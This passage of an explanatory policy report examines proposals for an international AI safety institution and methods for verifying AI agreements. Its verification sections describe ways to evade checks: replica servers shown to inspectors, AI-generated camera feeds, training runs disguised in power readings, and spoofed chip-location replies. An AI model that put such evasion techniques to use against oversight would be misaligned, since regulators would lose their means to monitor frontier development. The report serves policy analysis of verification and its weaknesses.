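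Chips would not give anyone access to a model whose weights the developer keeps private. The pools are also meant to help countries build and use AI, so evaluators would compete for time with universities and start-ups unless the owners reserved a share for safety testing. Even wealthy countries want more computing power. In March, ministers from Canada and Norway agreed to explore expanding access to it and working together on safety (Norwegian government, *Canada Norway joint statement on AI*, 2026). Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building for countries that need financial help. The fund would need to cover salaries and training as well as hardware, since a region with chips but no evaluators would still have to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do.

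## What kind of international institution could be built?

The leaders first ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and then to explore a new institution, but they do not name any mechanisms. The obvious candidates are the AI summits that began in 2023, two new UN bodies, the G7's Hiroshima process and a Council of Europe treaty. Governments already use these to discuss AI, study it and agree on principles, but none of them has inspectors.

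### The mechanisms that already exist

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, the last in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits bring together ministers and the heads of AI companies, which few other meetings do, and they have had some lasting results. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which has since appeared in several editions. The promise of shared risk thresholds that Computer Weekly reported came from the Seoul summit.

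The series of AI summits has no permanent staff, and each host chooses the agenda. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", while France's "Action" summit and India's "Impact" summit treated safety as one subject among many. No official is responsible for checking whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

The two UN bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, are more permanent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and others, with the first in Geneva in July 2026 and the second due in New York in 2027. Norway and Finland had already taken part in this process, joining the other Nordic countries in a statement at the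 UN's preparatory talks (Sweden's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025).

The panel can warn governments about a new danger, which governments can then discuss at the Dialogue. But the panel has no right to see a company's private test results, and neither body covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UN can therefore set up an advisory body over American objections, but it would find it much harder to set up one that needed to enter American laboratories.

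The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its code of conduct is addressed directly to AI developers, and the first of its 11 points calls for independent external testing, including before release. Canada, Germany and the European Commission helped to write the code, so they had made the Call's first request nearly three years earlier. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe how they follow the code in a questionnaire that the OECD publishes. The process is voluntary and nobody verifies the answers.

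The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU have all signed. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' finding that there is no concrete agreement on AI's security risks. It exempts national security and defence, and it lets each state decide how to apply its principles to private companies.

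States could add a protocol on frontier models to this treaty instead of writing a new treaty, though they would still have to negotiate and ratify the protocol. China would have difficulty joining, because a country that did not help draft the treaty can join only if all existing parties agree to invite it.

### Five possible models

People began proposing new AI institutions in earnest in 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, António Guterres supported a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others preferred the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as models. Two more possible models are the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

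| Body | Founding bargain | Main powers | Members | From proposal to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to use it for weapons | Publishes safety standards, inspects nuclear material, reports breaches to the UN Security Council | About 180 countries | Over three and a half years: December 1953 to July 1957 |
| ICAO | Countries accept one another's aircraft and pilots if they meet minimum standards | Adopts standards, from which countries can opt out by giving notice; audits governments | 193 countries | Nearly two and a half years: November 1944 to April 1947 |
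| FSB | Governments keep their legal powers over finance but coordinate their rules and review one another | Identifies risks, coordinates standards, monitors whether members apply them | Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, plus international bodies | Seven months: November 2008 to June 2009 |
| IPCC | Scientists assess the evidence, and governments approve the summary line by line | Publishes reports | 195 countries | About a year and a half: 1987 to November 1988 |
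| OPCW | All members give up chemical weapons, including those that had them, and keep access to trade in chemicals | Inspects weapons sites and private chemical plants, if necessary at short notice | 193 countries | 13 years: April 1984 to April 1997 |

(The starting dates are those of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech for the IAEA, the Chicago aviation conference for ICAO, the G20's request to enlarge an older forum for the FSB, the first formal proposal for the IPCC and the American draft treaty for the OPCW.)

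The two fastest to set up were the FSB and the IPCC, neither of which can inspect anyone. Governments created them without a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them. The OPCW, which can send inspectors into a private factory, took 13 years. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but one would expect this pattern because governments take longer to agree when they have to concede more.

The table makes the IAEA's creation look faster than it was. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have created a far stronger authority that owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities in the world. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Eisenhower's later proposal was much more modest. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, nine years after Eisenhower's proposal. At that pace, counting from the 2026 call, an AI institution would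 inspect its first laboratory in about 2035.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is probably the best model for setting standards. It cannot ground an aircraft itself, but it audits the national authorities that supervise airlines. Its standards matter because other governments can use the results to refuse aircraft from countries whose authorities fall below the minimum.

An AI body could work in the same way by checking, for example, whether Singapore's regulator made companies test their models properly. Members would then keep out models from countries that failed the audit. This would need far fewer inspectors than examining every model. It would also be easier to evade than the aviation system, because an aircraft has to land somewhere, while a user can reach a foreign model through the internet. Members could still stop their own banks, hospitals and ministries from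 buying models from those countries, and these are the customers a large developer would least want to lose.

Of the five, only the IAEA and the OPCW verify compliance on the ground. The OPCW's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection, in which one member asks inspectors to visit a site in another member country at short notice. The accused country has no right to refuse, but the Executive Council can block the request by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return.

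None of the five has a trigger like the one in the Call, which would have states meet when a technology reaches a certain level of ability. The IAEA's board can refer a country to the Security Council, but only after that country has broken its obligations. The World Health Organization is a closer precedent. Its director-general convenes an emergency committee of experts when an outbreak might threaten other countries, even if no government has done anything wrong. Convening states also takes few resources, so a new institution could begin with it, provided that members first agreed on what would trigger a meeting.

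*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a separate public-private partnership, the Frontier AI Collaborative, that would widen access to the technology. The IAEA, by contrast, both promotes nuclear technology and polices it, which critics have long seen as a conflict of interest. But help with the technology persuaded many countries to accept the policing.

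The Call's leaders offer access to expertise and evaluation, which may be a weaker incentive than reactors were. Access to a shared model would be a stronger one. Canada and Norway have already agreed to explore collaborating on frontier models with safety as a founding principle, according to a March statement by the Norwegian government (2026).

### Carney's technology stability board

Canada has made the most concrete proposal. Mark Carney, who was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis, became chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2011. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, links that appointment to his advocacy of Basel III, international rules that require large banks to keep more capital to absorb losses.

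His comments on AI draw on this experience. In June 2026, just after the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, he warned of "model risk". The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that he compared dependence on a few powerful models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

In the week before the Call, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after raising AI safety with other G20 countries. In November, Carney called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney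 warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He also proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had earlier suggested a similar body with nearly the same name, the "Geotechnology Stability Board". Its technical experts would work with national regulators to protect geopolitical stability from rapid changes in AI and respond when something went wrong.

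The FSB, the model for Carney's proposed board, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to identify dangers. Specialist committees then write standards, each government puts them into its own law, and the FSB checks which governments have done so. At its June 2026 meeting in London, for example, members discussed weaknesses in the financial system, the use of AI by financial firms and whether countries were implementing earlier agreements (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

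The FSB also publishes an annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. A technology board could copy this by listing the developers or models that need the most testing and leaving each government to require that testing.

Zeff and colleagues described Carney's body as one that would "help set norms and constraints", which fits this approach. But Solomon said that the board would evaluate models before their release, whereas the FSB does not examine individual banks. A board that did its own evaluations would need laboratories, security and hundreds of specialists, and would resemble a medicines regulator more than the FSB. Canada may not have settled the details yet.

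An AI body would also have less to build on than the FSB did. The FSB replaced a forum that had existed since 1999, and its members already had legal power over banks. Few countries have an AI regulator with comparable authority over frontier developers. The nearest equivalent to the old forum is the network of national AI institutes, most of which can test a model only if the company agrees.

Carney's comparison with 2008 also raises a problem that he does not seem to have addressed. In June he worried that a government could suddenly take away models on which other countries relied. But a safety board that persuaded governments to withdraw a dangerous model would cause the same kind of interruption. Financial regulators face a similar problem when a bank fails, so they require large banks to plan for an orderly closure. An AI board might likewise ask hospitals and power companies to show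 that they could switch to another model.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot do the job itself because it can act only within its financial mandate. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in August about frontier AI's effect on cyber risk and urged authorities to support "safe and responsible model release" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). But a model that could help make a biological virus would mostly be other bodies' responsibility.

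The best reason to copy this model is that an informal board could start within months. On 3 December Solomon said again that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). But members can ignore an informal board. The United States, for instance, missed the January 2023 date for applying the last part of Basel III, and no international body could do anything about it.

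### The United Nations or a smaller club?

The best argument for a UN institution is that people everywhere will live with the consequences of frontier AI. A group of rich countries would be making rules for Kenya and Barbados without asking them. Nearly universal membership also leaves companies fewer places to move to avoid the rules. The UN already has a scientific panel and an annual meeting to build on. States that helped to write a standard also have less excuse for ignoring it.

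The UN's 193 member countries can take years to agree, and many of them have neither a frontier developer nor many advanced chips. Within the UN, only the Security Council can force an unwilling state to comply, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Zeff and colleagues reported that France urged the Council in September to focus on AI and security. This could produce useful debates, but the Council will not act against either of the leading AI powers.

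The UN's advisers were cautious about creating a large agency. The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, argued that institutions must prepare for ever faster change and be "agile, networked, flexible". The body's final report in 2024 did not recommend creating an agency immediately, but said that one with monitoring and enforcement powers might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

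A small group can move faster, include the countries that matter most, and exclude governments that might use shared safety information to build more dangerous models. Its leaders still need expert staff. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto observed that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that all of them had been shocked by what Mythos could do to their cybersecurity.

Choosing members for an institution with limited membership would be awkward even among the Call's supporters. The Financial Stability Board (2026) has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China but only eight of the 20 countries on the Call's first list. A technology board with the same membership would exclude Norway and Finland, which launched the Call, as well as Kenya and Kazakhstan.

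The FSB softens this problem by consulting about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. Its history also suggests that a small club can grow, since the G7 founded its predecessor and the G20 then enlarged it. The OPCW's treaty encourages growth in another way, by restricting trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gives countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. If members of an AI club bought models only from countries that followed common testing rules, other countries would have a similar reason to join.

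It therefore seems more practical to start with a small club that publishes its conditions for joining. The club should not claim to speak for the world, and the UN panel could review its scientific work. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the search for a single institution had faded and that many people expected several overlapping ones instead. The danger is that these institutions will split along political lines, with one set for Washington's partners and another for Beijing's. Brookings already described a widening divide between the two in its account of the summer's summits.

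### Advice or inspection?

Supporters of an advisory body can point out that governments do not yet agree on the facts. Two proposals from 2023 describe bodies that would not need permission to enter laboratories. Mustafa Suleyman, Dario Amodei, Eric Schmidt and others proposed a panel, inspired by the IPCC, to assess the scientific evidence on AI safety (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*). The Carnegie Council (2023), a New York ethics institute, proposed the immediate creation of a global AI observatory to identify and spread good practices and standards.

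Inspection can also be premature, because inspectors need a rule to check against and evaluators have no settled way of measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Inspectors may also be spies. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used a UN weapons inspection team in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. China would remember this if foreigners asked to see its AI laboratories, and so would any American company whose research methods are worth billions of dollars.

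The case for inspection is that governments already have plenty of advice from Bengio's report and the UN panel. A third group of scientists reading the same published papers would add little, because the most important evidence is in companies' private records. Good advice also doesn't guarantee action. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. The IPCC could not have prevented that because it has no power over emissions, which is a reason to doubt that a similar panel could control AI. Even an advisory panel can lose its most important member, as the IPCC did when President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw in January 2026.

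Governments could start with a limited institution and give it more powers over time. The IAEA at first inspected only particular reactors and materials. After the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it began to inspect all declared nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons. It gained the means to look for undeclared material only in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme. An AI institution could begin by comparing reports from national institutes and later send its own staff to watch their tests. The risk is that governments may wait for a disaster before they take the next step, as they did with Iraq.

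An interim body could start before governments agree on a permanent one. Aviation had a provisional organisation from 1945, two years before ICAO formally existed. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* argues that charitable foundations should pay for a prototype now instead of funding more studies. Donors could hire staff and develop methods, but they could not give the prototype authority over companies. The prototype would also have to refuse money from people with large holdings in AI firms, or it would have the same independence problem as evaluators.

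### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The IAEA can do its work because nuclear material is scarce, physical and hard to make. Inspectors account for it by adding what arrives at a plant to what was already there, subtracting what leaves and comparing the result with what they find. The agency treats 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

This method fails for software. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing from the accounts. The thief could send a trillion-weight model of 1,000 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, and would then need only a small group of chips to run it. AI is also useful to almost everyone, so governments cannot confine it to a few hundred guarded sites as they do with plutonium.

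The nuclear comparison works better for training. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of advanced chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and only a few companies in the world can make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips, although methods for checking what they are doing are much less developed. An agency might therefore be able to monitor who is building the next frontier model, but it would have little chance of recovering one that had leaked. Better training methods will also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has a physical minimum.

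Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it looks. OPCW inspectors have visited thousands of commercial chemical plants since 1997, under laws each member government passes to make its companies admit them. The chemical industry took part in the treaty negotiations and helped design rules to protect its trade secrets. But the US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An American AI law would almost certainly have a similar exception, and a president could use it often because many officials regard AI as a strategic asset.

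The politics are a more serious difficulty. Under the 1968 treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and the other members accepted inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support this because it mainly restrained other countries. An AI institution would have to inspect the leading AI countries first, because the most dangerous models are in their laboratories. Eisenhower's bargain would offer these countries little, since they already have the technology a new agency would share.

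The chemical weapons treaty is more encouraging, because the United States and Russia accepted inspections and destroyed their declared stockpiles. But by then both saw little military value in the weapons, and neither the United States nor China thinks that about AI. They might still accept limits on something they both feared, such as a model that neither could control, but a general agreement to hold back their best models would require far more of them than the chemical treaty did.

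### Could a global body become too powerful?

Some people who fear uncontrolled AI also fear that an international agency set up to control it would have too much power. An agency that could license every frontier model would decide which companies could compete, and perhaps what billions of people could ask an AI. Its staff would know the secrets of every leading laboratory. Citizens could not vote it out, and a company or country that it treated unfairly would have no other authority to turn to. If authoritarian governments gained influence over the agency, they could end up controlling AI in the name of "human control".

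The danger would be greatest if the institution also built or held the most capable models, because anyone who took it over, from inside or outside, would have the models too. This is a good reason to keep a shared international laboratory separate from the inspectors, even though sharing the technology might attract more members.

Power over AI is already concentrated. In June the US government cut foreign users off from two leading models with a single order, and a handful of executives decide what their companies build and release. An international body could limit that power by giving other countries reliable information and a say in the standards. It would need very little authority to do this. The institution outlined in the Call, for instance, could not stop a company or switch off a model.

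History suggests that an international agency is more likely to be captured by a powerful member than to rule the world. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. An AI institution could protect itself to some extent with a fixed term for its director, a limit on any one country's share of the budget and published reasons for its decisions. A court or independent panel could hear appeals from companies. These protections would be much easier to write into the founding document than to add after the institution has gained stronger powers.

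## How could promises be verified, and when would states be convened?

The Call's leaders want an international AI body to "enable verification" and to bring states together when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't explain how anyone would check that promises were being kept or tell when a model had crossed the threshold. Researchers were working on both problems well before the Call. Governments could start using some of their methods within a year, while others exist only as designs.

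### What a verifier has to establish

A treaty might bar companies from releasing a very large model until outsiders have tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking such a rule into four parts. The verifier must confirm that the model's size and training data match what the company declared. Someone must then run the agreed tests on that model. The verifier must also check that known data centres are not running other large jobs undeclared, and that no large data centre is missing from the list.

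A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Even excellent tests of declared models achieve little if a company can train another model in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. They build their system around chips because electricity has too many other uses to be a good sign of AI work, and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

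A company may also sell a different model from the one outsiders tested. A hash, a short code computed from a file, solves most of this problem because changing a single weight in the model changes the code. The company registers the hash of the tested version, and an inspector later compares it with the hash of the version in use. But routine updates change the hash too, so states would have to agree how much a company may alter a model before it needs new tests.

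### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, much as governments register cars. New chips are the easiest to register because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory used with them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every new chip before it shipped.

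Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a data centre of 10,000 chips.

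A registry records only where a chip is claimed to be. A trusted server can check that claim remotely by sending the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If the signal goes there and back within that time, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

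*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for an industry of this size. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia, which is developing its own version.

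An owner could delay the replies to obscure a chip's location, or use unusually fast private cables to make a distant chip seem closer than it is. Someone who took over the timing servers could falsify the measurements. The check also fails while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would move it.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a simpler alternative that no government yet uses. An authority would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. If an owner had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would have a 4% chance of missing all the sold ones (0.9^30). Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit.

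American officials may adopt location checks first, to stop smugglers from getting around export controls. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such checks on exported chips. Most schemes only report that a chip has left its permitted area and leave the response to a regulator. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware itself enforces the limit. Governments that saw the United States cut foreigners off from two models in June would probably be reluctant to buy chips that another country could disable.

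### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, check serial numbers and compare them with the owner's records. This method is effective and the best established, but it takes a lot of labour.

Inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a US server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that were already in China, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by choosing a few machines at random, switching them on and using the chips' secret keys to verify their identity.

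Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could replace the camera feed with AI-generated video. The inspector can make this harder by asking the operator to do something unpredictable, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code the inspector has just chosen.

A data centre's electricity use gives a clue to what its chips are doing, which a count of the chips does not reveal. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's demand for power rises and falls regularly. Demand is much less regular when the same chips are answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect this pattern with a meter that the operator does not control and that takes at least two readings a second.

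In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of periods without training. That would still mean about three false alarms over a day's 288 periods, so a verifier would do better to judge the whole day's readings together. An operator can disguise the beat by making the amount of work vary wildly from cycle to cycle. The best version of this trick hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

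These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings and have not tested the method in a working data centre. Other computing jobs that run in a regular cycle can also set off the alarm.

A verifier could monitor data traffic as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and time-stamp everything entering or leaving a data centre. If a verifier later questioned the operator's account, the operator would have to produce work that matched the hashes. So far the device is a schematic design.

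Companies could also keep a record of all their computing for auditors to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a database listing each job, the chip-hours it took and the model involved. They concede that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to show roughly how a company divides its resources, but for a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for a very large training run.

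### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Companies will resist any inspection that exposes their weights or training methods, so researchers have looked for records that prove a claim without revealing those secrets. A model learns through many small updates. After each one, software can store a fingerprint of the model and the data just used. Each fingerprint is linked to the previous one, so nobody can alter the record later without breaking the chain. The verifier repeats some updates chosen at random and checks that the results match.

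*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested such a system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, another name for weights. With the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating. If a verifier repeats a random 1% of the updates, a company that falsified 300 of them has about a 5% chance of escaping, by the same arithmetic as for 300 clean test runs, though a company that falsified only one would probably escape.

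The system has to run on the machines of the company it is checking. Liu and Sharma assume that the company cannot tamper with the protected program that signs the record, but a government's engineers might be able to. The verifier also needs the finished model, although it does not learn how the company trained the model. Baker and colleagues suggest handling secrets like these in a small computing centre that the verifier operates and the company guards, so that little more than a "pass" or "fail" can leave the building. A frontier model may have a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

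Cryptography could in principle remove the need to hand over the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. However, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving the whole training process would take a prohibitive amount of computation for large models. Its method proves only that a particular hidden model achieves a particular score on a given set of texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations tested took 131 seconds to prove, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof does not show how the company trained the model or whether it has a better one.

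For safety tests, the most advanced option is a chip with a sealed area, where the verifier's questions can be run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's material. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough for rival states to rely on. In 2024, Intel reported 55 flaws in such security features, counting both its own and those of its competitor AMD.

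### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A company would find it harder to conceal a project from hundreds of employees than to keep a meter from detecting it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini lists 1,254, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. They suggest letting employees see some of what their company has declared, since engineers can report a false statement only if they know the company made it. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer to stop employees from talking.

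Money and protection would help whistleblowers come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also recommends offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Without asylum, a programme would probably work much better in California than in a country that imprisons people for revealing state secrets.

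States could set up such a programme quickly, because it needs no new technology. A government could defeat it by using a small, carefully chosen team and watching it closely. The method will also get weaker as AI does more of the research, since fewer people will know what is going on. Inspectors can also interview staff, as the chemical weapons treaty allows, but people can rehearse their answers.

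Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission, using satellites, intercepted messages, financial records and informants. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly accepted this kind of monitoring and forbade the parties from interfering with it.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with a tenth of the power can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or a hospital, and one with a hundredth fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

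An intelligence agency that finds a violation may be unable to prove it without revealing its source, and most countries would have to trust the claims of a few powerful ones. Those countries have good reason to be cautious, because American and British intelligence wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But if an agreement included the United States and China, each would want to catch the other cheating, and smaller members would benefit from that rivalry.

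Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around most of the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. A verification system that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on visits, whistleblowers and intelligence, with location checks added as chips began to support them. That might be enough to catch a company building a huge secret data centre, but it would be much weaker against a government that spread the work over many small sites.

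### Counting operations

States also need to agree which models the rules cover and when they should meet. The simplest measure is training compute, because anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model. With 300 billion parameters and 56 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.6 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count. Reinforcement learning after this main training stage adds to the total.

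The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Treaty proposals differ more widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a ban above 10^24, making it the strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Anthony Aguirre, the critic of the Call, proposed a ban above 10^27 in 2025, a thousand times higher.

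Any fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same results with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

| Line, in operations | Where it applies | Text a 300-billion-parameter model could learn from | Operations for the same ability after one year | After two years |
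|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the strictest draft treaty | 0.56 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | Extra duties in the EU | 5.6 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10^26 | Frontier model laws in California and New York | 56 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10^27 | Ban in Aguirre's proposal | 560 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

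After about 15 months, a developer could therefore match a model at California's threshold while staying below the EU's lower one. The sixfold figure is an average, and Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so the table is least reliable for its smallest numbers.

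Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that one measure of OpenAI's models had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Part of that speedup could come from more computing, so it can't be converted directly into a new efficiency figure.

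In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The worry is fair, though another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

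Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would need about 290 days for 10^26 operations. If training became six times as efficient each year, the same site could produce an equally capable model in 48 days a year later and in eight days the year after that, leaving whistleblowers and spies much less time to notice.

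States could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more and more companies and universities. Baker and colleagues think verification cannot keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. It could still give governments time to prepare defences before the newest abilities spread.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using a measure that is closer to ability, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Kaplan describes the idea as a set of "common limits", under which each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought pretraining loss was a good candidate for one such measure.

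A limit based on loss would not become outdated in the way a compute limit does, because loss reflects improvements in training efficiency. A proof like the one Liang and colleagues developed might eventually let a company demonstrate its model's loss without revealing the model. But Kaplan says that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing software and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Second, companies would have to use the same test texts. Third, they would have to keep those texts out of their training data.

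### Testing for abilities

The Call's leaders chose capability thresholds, which are closer to what people fear. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, one threshold companies use is a model's ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

To find out whether a model has reached such a threshold, a company may ask novices to simulate the main steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The result is often unclear. If eight of 20 people succeed with the model and four of 20 without it, the model may have doubled their chances, but a difference that large could easily be luck. The threshold itself may also contain a word like "significantly", which honest experts can interpret differently.

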